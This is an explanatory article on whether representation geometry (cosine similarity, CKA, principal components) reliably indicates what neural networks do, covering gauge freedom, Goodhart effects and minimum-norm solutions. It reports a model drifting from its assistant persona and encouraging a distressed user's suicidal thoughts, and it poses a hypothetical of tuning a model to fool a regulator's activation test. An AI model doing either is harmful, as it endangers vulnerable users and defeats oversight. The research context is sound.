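# Representation geometry as a proxy for what a neural network does

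## What do representation geometry and functional behaviour mean?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which yields a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions and measure the distances and angles between points, the directions in which they spread, and the boundaries that divide one group from another. These relations make up the network's representation geometry. Researchers take them as signs of what the network has learned, which information it uses and how it will behave. A geometric measurement then serves as a proxy, a quantity they measure or optimise in place of the one they care about.

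For example, developers train a chatbot to answer as a helpful assistant, but the underlying language model can play many other characters and sometimes slips into one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a geometric sign of this slip. They had each of three open models play 275 characters, including a reviewer, a pirate and a ghost, and averaged the model's internal numbers over each character's replies. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The difference is a direction in the space of those internal numbers, called the Assistant Axis, and the position of any new reply along it is a single number.

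Lu and colleagues interpret that number as the degree to which a model is in its default Assistant character. In a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the number moved away from the Assistant end over successive turns, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding the number within its normal range mitigated this, and across the researchers' tests it lowered the rate of harmful or bizarre replies without reducing capability. The number measures a position in space, and it is useful as a warning sign of harmful replies only because the researchers compared it with the replies and found that changing the position changed the replies.

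### Layers, activations and outputs

A network consists of layers, each a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. A network with L layers is the composition f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, in the notation of *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). The first layer acts on the input, and each later layer acts on the previous layer's output. A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers the layer returns for that input. If the layer has D neurons, the activation has D entries and is a point in D-dimensional space. Stacking the activations for N inputs as rows gives an N-by-D table R, the layer's representation of those inputs.

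The readout is the part of the network after the chosen layer. If h(x) is the layer's activation at input x and g is the readout, the network's output is f(x) = g(h(x)). An image classifier outputs a probability for each class. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and builds a reply one token at a time. Geometric measures depend only on h, while behaviour depends on both h and g.

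Most current language models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a channel called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a running total to which each layer adds its result. Later layers compute from the sum. A researcher therefore has to choose a layer and a position in the text before measuring anything. Lu and colleagues mostly used the middle layer and averaged over all the tokens of a reply.

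### Measures of geometry

The cosine similarity of two activations u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a similarity of 1 although they lie far apart.

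A related quantity, the projection w · h, measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w of length 1. For example, a reply's position along the Assistant Axis is a projection. Interpreting a projection as the strength of a concept assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

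Comparing a network's representations of N inputs with one another gives an N-by-N matrix of similarities. For pictures of a cat, a dog and a lorry, the matrix might hold 0.8 for the cat and the dog and 0.2 for either animal and the lorry. Its size depends on the number of inputs, not neurons, so researchers can use it to compare networks of different widths. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular score, from 0 to 1, that uses such matrices to measure how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs.

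Principal components describe how the points spread. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The effective dimension counts how many components matter. One common formula is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along component i. It gives D if the variance is equal in all D directions and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one direction. Another method is to count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19, depending on the model, to reach 70% of the variance among their character averages. The first component ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. But in ordinary chat, the components of this "persona space" covered only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations. The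 content and syntax of the replies probably account for much of the rest.

Two classes of input are linearly separable at a layer if a flat boundary divides their activations. That is, some direction w and threshold b satisfy w · h > b for every activation h from one class and w · h < b for every activation h from the other. In thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split a few hundred points, whatever their labels, so the informative test is whether the same boundary also classifies new inputs correctly.

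The mathematics does not determine which of these measures corresponds to behaviour. Cognitive scientists face the same difficulty when they use distances between a model's representations to predict people's response times or their judgements of how typical an example is of its category. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees in advance that the chosen metric corresponds to psychologically meaningful structure.

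*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averages CKA over every pair of layers in two models. On this average, a model can score below 1 when compared with itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. Even so, the similarity of two models showed consistent trends with how they behaved when they interacted, under all four variants of CKA in the study and both ways of summarising the layers.

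### Function and how to test it

A network's function, or functional behaviour, is the map from inputs to outputs that it computes. Nobody can check this map on every possible input, so in practice a claim about function is a claim about a specified set of inputs.

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the output is correct, is the simplest test, but it is coarse. Two classifiers can each be right on 90% of a set of images and still disagree on 20% of the set, if they make their errors on different images. Measures of agreement detect this by comparing the two models' outputs on each input, using either the chosen classes or the full probabilities.

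ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, uses both kinds of test. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), it takes models with the same architecture and dataset that differ only in training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. For each pair of models, it computes the similarity of their final hidden layers and the gap in their accuracy, then checks whether the two quantities rank the pairs consistently. Another test replaces the accuracy gap with differences between individual predictions.

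A harder test uses shifted inputs, which differ systematically from the training data, such as sketches given to a network trained on photographs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models may agree merely because the test inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences between them. Open-ended text is difficult to score because a question such as "Who are you?" has no single correct answer. Researchers often have a second language model grade the replies against written criteria, as Lu and colleagues did, so the measurement of behaviour includes the grader's errors.

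### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable, but this does not show that the network uses it.

In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations during a run. Ablation removes a direction, patching copies in values from another run, and steering adds a vector. If changing a piece of information this way changes the output, that is evidence of causal use, meaning the output depends on that information.

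A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that learns to rewrite each of a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. Barez and colleagues caution that an SAE may reproduce the network's outputs by different means, and so contain features the network lacks.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A proxy that works well may stop working once people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It develops four kinds that Garrabrant had named earlier: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

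Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measured score M equals the true value G plus a random error, choosing the highest M favours both a high G and a large positive error, so the chosen item's G tends to fall short of its M. Researchers run into this when they try many layers and keep the one that scores best, which is common practice. Barez and colleagues cite one such search, over layers and token positions, for the direction that best steers a model towards or away from refusing requests.

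If a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every layer of a 32-layer network, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the 32 scores will be about 84% on average. Neighbouring layers in a real network share much of their error, which makes this inflation smaller, and testing the top-scoring layer on fresh inputs removes it. Choosing the layer with the top score is still reasonable, since a high M goes with a higher G on average, but the 84% overstates that layer's accuracy.

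Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is pushed outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that the relationship may fail there because it was only a simple approximation, or because a different process takes over. Steering along the Assistant Axis produced something close to this. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations slightly away from the Assistant end, the models took on the characters in their instructions more fully. When they pushed further, the models tended to speak in a mystical or theatrical manner. The balance between the two effects varied by model. Distance from the Assistant end therefore correlated with readiness to play an assigned part only over a moderate range.

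Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without changing whatever made it informative. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher alters the marks on a test, which raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Similarly, suppose accurate classifiers tend to hold their classes far apart in activation space, so a developer adds a reward for distance between classes to the training objective. Training can increase that distance by spreading the classes along a direction that has no weight in the readout, which leaves every output unchanged. Choosing among finished networks cannot have this effect, because it doesn't change them.

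Adversarial Goodhart requires another party who has different aims, knows the proxy and exploits it. An example would be a company that tuned a model to pass a regulator's test of the model's activations but left in place the behaviour that concerned the regulator.

### Mismatch without optimisation

A proxy mismatch is any difference between what a proxy indicates and the actual state of the property it stands for. A mismatch is a Goodhart effect if selecting or optimising for the proxy creates or widens it, but a proxy can also be wrong when nobody has selected or optimised for it.

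Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found a mismatch between geometry and behaviour. They fine-tuned 24 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, training each a little further towards a particular trait, such as humility or the pursuit of resources. For each copy, they measured the average shift in its layer-31 activations over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. If angles mirrored behaviour, traits that work against each other should have produced shifts in opposing directions, with negative cosines.

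Much of this came from a shift common to all the fine-tuned copies, which made up about half the length of each direction. After Hunter and colleagues subtracted this shift, pairs of traits that their analysis of behaviour had placed at opposite poles were still no more opposed in activation space than random pairs (p = 0.68). Nobody had used the angles to train or select the models, so optimisation of the proxy cannot explain the result. The neutral prompts might explain part of it, since opposite traits may point in opposite directions only on prompts that elicit those traits.

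The border between mismatch and Goodhart effect is less clear in the regressional case. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the original law does not seem to concern this phenomenon, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some force, because the noise is present before anyone selects. But in the example of the 32 layers, the errors average out to zero over all the layers but not over the selected ones. Selection therefore produces a systematic overestimate, which is enough to count as a Goodhart effect under the definition above.

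To tell whether selection or training caused a mismatch between geometry and behaviour, a researcher has to compare them before and after that step. A single comparison on a finished model can reveal a mismatch but cannot show where it came from. Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always do damage. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to formal work that separates cases where it still serves the intended goal from cases where it harms that goal.

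## Why can networks that behave identically have different geometry?

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for two inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The readout takes only the second coordinate, so the outputs are 1 and −1. The activations are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. Now multiply the first coordinate by 10. The activations become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98, but the outputs are still 1 and −1.

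Stretching the second coordinate instead gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98. This time the readout has to change too. Reducing its weight on the second coordinate from 1 to 0.1 keeps the outputs at 1 and −1. A researcher who looked only at the cosine could conclude that the layer represents the two inputs as nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending on which version of the network they examined.

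When any layer's activation h feeds into a weight matrix W, we can replace h with Qh and W with WQ⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, without changing what the next layer receives, because (WQ⁻¹)(Qh) = Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change of description that leaves everything observable the same.

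After the change, the dot product of two activations u and v is uᵀQᵀQv. If Q is a rotation or reflection, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and all lengths and angles stay the same. Any other Q changes some angles, unless it rescales all directions equally. Every invertible Q preserves linear separability, because a boundary w · h = b in the old space corresponds to (wQ⁻¹) · (Qh) = b in the new one.

Cain measured the effect in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, applying an invertible matrix to the hidden activations and putting its inverse into the classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. Roughly eight of the ten stayed, with an average overlap of 0.72 (the number of images on both lists divided by the number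 on either).

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the change in cosine was smaller (0.05) and the overlap was the same. These changes grew with the ratio of Q's largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1 the cosines did not change, and at 20, 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour.

Cain chose these matrices, so the results show how much the geometry can change without affecting the outputs, but not how much it varies among trained networks. Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, which means rescaling the activations so that their mean square is the same in every direction. Versions of a layer that differ only by an invertible Q then have the same cosines. For example, whitening turns (10, 1) and (10, −1) back into (1, 1) and (1, −1). But it gives the first coordinate, which the readout does not use, as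 much weight as the second, so the resulting cosine of 0 still provides little information about the function.

### Limits from nonlinearities and normalisation

The weights before the layer can absorb Q only if the step that produces h is linear. Most networks instead apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Mixing two neurons before a ReLU gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, which rules out most choices of Q. Two exact symmetries always remain in a ReLU layer. One reorders the neurons, and the other multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. This rescaling is enough to change cosines.

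Transformers add a further restriction, because they normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that normalisation, biases and neuron-by-neuron nonlinearities all depend on the choice of coordinates, so the full freedom to change coordinates is exact only in the linear parts of the model. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes which changes still preserve the function of the whole model. RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. It permits any rotation or reflection of the residual stream, if the neighbouring weights change to match. LayerNorm, an older type, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so it permits only the rotations and reflections that leave the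 direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

The permitted changes all preserve lengths and angles, so the tenfold stretch in the opening example is not an exact symmetry of the residual stream in such a model, and cosines, CKA and the variance along each principal component are the same in every equivalent version. This limits the gauge argument, since much of the work on language models measures the residual stream.

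Rotation can still change measures that refer to individual coordinates. Karasan examined parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components to keep. It shuffles the values within each coordinate, recomputes the components, and keeps the original components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled ones. Karasan rotated the residual streams of five small language models in five ways each and confirmed that the outputs stayed the same. In the median comparison, the number of components kept changed for 79% of the texts, typically by 2 out of about 39. A score built on those components was used to classify whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence for an answer, and the classification flipped in 26% of cases. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 classifications. Scores that Karasan built from dot products alone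 changed by less than one part in ten million.

Geometry can vary more freely inside a transformer's blocks. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that layer normalisation acts on a block's input and does not interact with the weights inside, so reciprocal rescaling within a ReLU block still leaves the block's output exactly unchanged. The same reasoning applies to rescaling its hidden neurons one at a time, which changes the angles between hidden activations.

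### The solutions of a two-layer linear network

The equivalent versions of one network may not be all the solutions to a task. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of solutions for a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x, where h = W₁x is the hidden activation and W₂ is the readout.

If the hidden layer is wide enough, the mean squared error on the training data reaches its minimum exactly when

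W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ,

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and Σᵧₓ is the average of yxᵀ. This condition applies to the product W₂W₁ and leaves the two factors free to trade off against each other. Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution. In the table, X holds the training inputs as columns, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their hidden activations.

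| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

A least-squares solution gives no response to input directions that never occur in the training data, while a general solution may respond to them in any way. On the training data itself the two classes have the same freedom. The hidden activation for a training input has the form

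h = Q s(x) + Γ n(x).

Here s(x) lists the input's values, suitably scaled, along the directions that matter for the task, and n(x) is the part of the input that varies in the data but is irrelevant to the targets. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, because the readout can undo it. Γ is also free, apart from a condition that ensures the readout can cancel n(x).

To show how little this rules out, Braun and colleagues trained a network on a task in which each item has a place in a hierarchy. The inputs were random vectors, and the targets recorded which branches of the hierarchy each item belonged to. The researchers then picked an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but none of it came from the hierarchy.

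The minimum-norm classes exclude the elephant because stretching increases the norm. Suppose there is one hidden neuron and the product w₂w₁ has to equal 4. The weights (2, 2) have a sum of squares of 8, whereas (4, 1) gives 17 and (8, 0.5) gives 64.25. Minimising the sum fixes the stretch at 2. In a wider layer, it fixes the stretch in every direction and leaves only rotations and reflections, which do not change dot products. Minimising the norm also removes activity that the readout does not use. In the opening example, minimising the representation norm sets the first coordinate to 0, so the two activations point in opposite directions, as the outputs do.

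However, the two minimum-norm classes have different similarity matrices, although they coincide if the inputs are whitened. In the hierarchy task, minimising the representation norm produced similarities that followed the hierarchy, while minimising the weight norm mixed the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each minimise one of these norms, and still score below a perfect match. Conversely, changing W₂ alone gives a network with the same hidden geometry but a different function.

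Braun and colleagues also simulated a network whose weights kept changing while it continued to solve its task. The outputs stayed constant, but a linear decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start soon failed. Neuroscientists have observed that an animal's neural responses to a stimulus can drift over time while its behaviour stays stable, and the simulation shows that such drift can happen without any change in function.

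### What makes geometry follow the task

Trained networks often have hidden geometry that reflects the task, but in the linear network this geometry does not improve generalisation. Braun and colleagues proved that the error on a second dataset depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. Any hidden arrangement compatible with the best product therefore does equally well, even one that does not reflect the task.

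Robustness to noisy inputs fails as an explanation for the same reason. If the noise in each input has variance σ², the expected loss is

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant,

which again involves only the product. Input noise favours the least-squares class, whose hidden geometry is almost arbitrary.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations, so large activations amplify it, and an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected loss over P training examples is

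(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant).

This quantity defines the minimum-representation-norm class, so a network that has to tolerate errors in its own weights must have the unique, task-specific similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share geometry because of pressures like this, including training methods that favour small weights. Their theorems describe where the solutions lie, but not which one a given training method reaches.

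They tested the idea beyond linear networks by training a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits. The network started from small weights, and its hidden activations came to group the digits by class. The researchers then optimised the weights so that the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Keeping these predictions the same is a weaker condition than preserving the network's function.

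A stricter version used changes that leave the network's function unchanged: rescaling neurons, duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding neurons with outgoing weights of 0. These changes hid the class structure in the similarity matrix. With almost no noise in the weights, the altered networks had the same test error as the originals, but their error rose faster as the noise increased. Networks with duplicated neurons tolerated noise better than those with the other two changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

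In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) turned these manipulations into a theory for networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of exact symmetries changes hidden activations only by adding, duplicating and scaling features. A feature here is one neuron's responses across the inputs. The similarity matrix is therefore a weighted sum of an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features whose effects cancel or never reach the output.

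As a ReLU network gets wider, the range of similarity scores it can have with a fixed reference, such as a set of brain recordings, grows until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as is common with images, those limits are generally correlations of 1 and −1. Guaranteeing that the range reaches its limits requires P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the minimum for P inputs, or 4,949 more for 100 images. Theiss and colleagues also found conditions under which minimising the weight norm restores a unique matrix, which weights each feature by its contribution to the output.

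### Fractured entangled representations

Most of these examples come from people who altered networks to change their geometry. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that reached the same outputs by different kinds of search. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network produces each image by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour, so one picture shows the network's output at every pixel. A researcher can draw each hidden neuron's activity in the same way.

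Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, converted it into a standard layered form, gave it new random weights, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The trained network drew a skull that looked identical. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular, patchy patterns, and symmetry emerged only at the output.

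Changing some single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, and that these may impair generalisation, creativity and continual learning in large models.

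Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network would look orderly in a different set of coordinates, although gauge freedom leaves this possible. They looked at principal components instead of neurons and still found disorder. They also moved all the weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of coordinates for the activations, and the Picbreeder skull again changed in more meaningful ways than the trained network's. This fits the results on noise in the weights. Networks with the same outputs can differ in how those outputs change when the weights do, which matters for any further training.

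The evidence covers three Picbreeder images in detail and rests largely on visual judgement of the neurons and the altered pictures. Picbreeder also differs from ordinary training in several ways, including human selection, a growing architecture and the absence of a fixed target, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these produced the orderly network. The evidence for large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Either separate counting mechanisms for different objects or a single unreliable mechanism would explain this result.

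### Contravariance theory

The opposing view starts from the idea that the harder a task is, the less the networks that solve it vary. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins named this the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives the principle a mathematical form and uses it to explain why networks trained on images or language often resemble the brain.

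In the paper's terms, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's values, before the nonlinearity, into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match one to one, up to a rescaling. The first theorem is that if two successive layers are weakly aligned, then all the neurons in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses are strongly aligned. A ReLU neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero, and no linear map can remove the bend. So if the layers still match linearly after the nonlinearity, the neurons in the two networks must bend at the same places. The share of matched neurons is at least m/d, where m is the smallest number of the layer's neurons that a solution to the task can use and d is the layer's width. The paper uses m/d to measure how hard the task is for that layer.

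A second theorem extends this backwards through the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and contain no redundant neurons, then, except for a vanishingly small set of weights, they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer the theorem covers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They also prove a version for approximate alignment, in which the squared error can grow by a constant factor at each layer, but they have not calculated these factors for real architectures. If the error doubled at each of ten layers, the squared error would grow about a million times, and the bound would be useful only if the final layers matched almost perfectly.

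In transformers, the one-to-one matching applies to the hidden neurons of the ReLU blocks and, in a modified form, to the attention heads. The residual stream aligns only up to a linear map and a shift, so its coordinates need not match between models.

Yamins and Nayebi accept that common similarity scores can miss the alignment their theorems guarantee, and they prove it for CKA. Suppose a function needs two features that are uncorrelated and equally variable across the inputs. Network A has M copies of the first and one of the second, network B has one copy of the first and M of the second, and each readout divides a feature's weight among its copies. The two networks compute the same function, and a linear map converts one hidden layer into the other. If q₁ and q₂ are the features' contributions to the centred similarity matrix, the matrices are Mq₁ + q₂ and q₁ + Mq₂, and so

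CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

The score is 1 when M = 1, about 0.20 when M = 10 and 0.02 when M = 100. Counting each distinct feature once, at a standard size, restores the score to 1. Researchers can do this in a small network with known features, but in a large one they would first have to determine which neurons are redundant.

The theorems are compatible with those of Braun and Theiss and their colleagues because the assumption of minimality removes the freedom to add and duplicate neurons. The disagreement is about whether real networks are close to minimal. Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold for networks with spare capacity, because the set of solutions may not shrink if developers build larger models for harder tasks. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have many redundant weights and still use most of the neurons in each layer, and that language models keep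 improving as they grow. That improvement shows that some of the added neurons are useful, but any number of the others could be redundant. Yamins and Nayebi have not estimated m for a real network, but they propose doing so by pruning neurons, or by retraining models with narrower layers to find the width at which performance begins to fall.

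## Do similar representations mean similar behaviour?

Networks can produce the same outputs with different geometry, but researchers more often reason in the other direction. They find that two models arrange a set of inputs in much the same way, and infer that the models do much the same thing. The usual score for this is linear CKA, the version of centred kernel alignment based on dot products. Let X and Y be tables of two layers' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting the mean of each column. Then

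CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between the similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, if we read each matrix as one long list of numbers.

Some differences between X and Y do not affect the CKA score. Subtracting the column means removes any constant shift. Rotating or reflecting the activations, or reordering the neurons, leaves XXᵀ unchanged, and an overall change of scale cancels out. The formula does not include the readout. CKA also gives very little weight to directions in which the activations vary only slightly.

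Suppose a layer has two neurons and we test it on four inputs. The first neuron's activations are 3f₁, where f₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the second's are f₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1). The readout assigns an input to class A if the second neuron is positive and to class B otherwise, so the output depends only on f₂. Now delete f₂ by setting the second neuron to 0. The similarity matrix changes from 9f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ to 9f₁f₁ᵀ, and

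CKA = 9/√82 ≈ 0.994.

The first two inputs belong to different classes but now have identical activations, and so do the last two. No readout can classify more than half of them correctly. Deleting f₁ instead would change none of the outputs, but CKA would fall to 1/√82, or about 0.11.

In general, if we delete some of a layer's principal components and compare the result with the original, CKA is √(Σ_kept λᵢ² / Σ_all λᵢ²), where λᵢ is the variance along component i. Squaring the variances exaggerates the differences between them, so in the example f₁ has 9 times the variance of f₂ but 81 times the weight.

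*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, on average over many possible tasks. To see why, let z list a random target value for each input. A linear readout fitted to z with a heavy penalty on large weights gives predictions proportional to XXᵀz. If the entries of z are independent, with mean 0 and equal variance, the average dot product between the two layers' predictions is proportional to the numerator of CKA. But a model performs particular tasks, and the average can hide a complete failure on one of them. In the example, the predictions agree perfectly when the target is f₁, but when the target is f₂, the original layer predicts 4f₂ and the altered layer predicts 0 for every input.

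### Early tests on BERT

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared CKA with two older kinds of score. The orthogonal Procrustes distance scales both tables of activations to the same total size, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and takes the remaining squared error, which lies between 0 and 2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the activations correlate most strongly. These correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map, so stretching doesn't affect them. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

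Deleting f₂ changes the three scores by very different amounts. The CKA distance (1 minus the score) is 0.006, the Procrustes distance is 0.10, and the PWCCA distance is 0.25 if the missing direction counts as a correlation of 0. The scores are not entirely independent, since Yamins and Nayebi show that high linear CKA implies high similarity on a scaled version of Procrustes.

Ding and colleagues wanted a score that responds to changes in function and stays stable under changes that don't matter. They first deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They called the change detectable once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also trained probes on the remaining components to sort film reviews into two sentiment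 classes.

| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect a change until only about 23 of the layer's 768 components remained, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA was the most sensitive measure, but it failed to ignore differences that have little effect on behaviour. It placed the seventh layers of two models trained from different random seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, even though such models behave similarly on familiar inputs. CKA did better on this comparison.

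Probe accuracy is also a proxy for function. These copies of BERT had learned to model language but had not been trained to classify sentiment. The fall to 63% means a new linear classifier could recover less sentiment information from the layer, not that BERT's own predictions changed.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank models by their behaviour. For each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and correlated the others' distances from it with their differences in accuracy. In the tests with sentiment probes, they measured accuracy with a new classifier. In the others, they used the complete model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs but calculated the distances from familiar ones. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

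| What varied, and the measure of accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds; sentences that turn on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds; sentences that turn on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
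| Training seed; corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not available |

The correlations are high for probes and mostly low for complete models, perhaps partly because depth and deletion change a representation far more than a new seed does. In the third test, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and all three scores detected this large difference moderately well.

### Changing CKA without changing function

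CKA can also be low when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can fall when a subset of the activations moves a long way in one direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the move doesn't affect anything the network computes afterwards.

In the extreme case, only one of N points moves. As its distance from the others grows, the CKA between the original and altered representations approaches

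(1/(N − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √d,

where x is the point's original position relative to the mean and d is the effective dimension. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and a point of typical length, the limit is about 0.0005. The other 9,999 points keep their positions relative to one another, but the distant point accounts for nearly all the variance, so it dominates the similarity matrix.

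Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. Moving a single photograph's activation lowered CKA substantially, but only when they moved it a long way. When they moved a whole class's activations away from the boundaries between classes, CKA fell quickly towards 0, but one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy. They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values between layers, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%.

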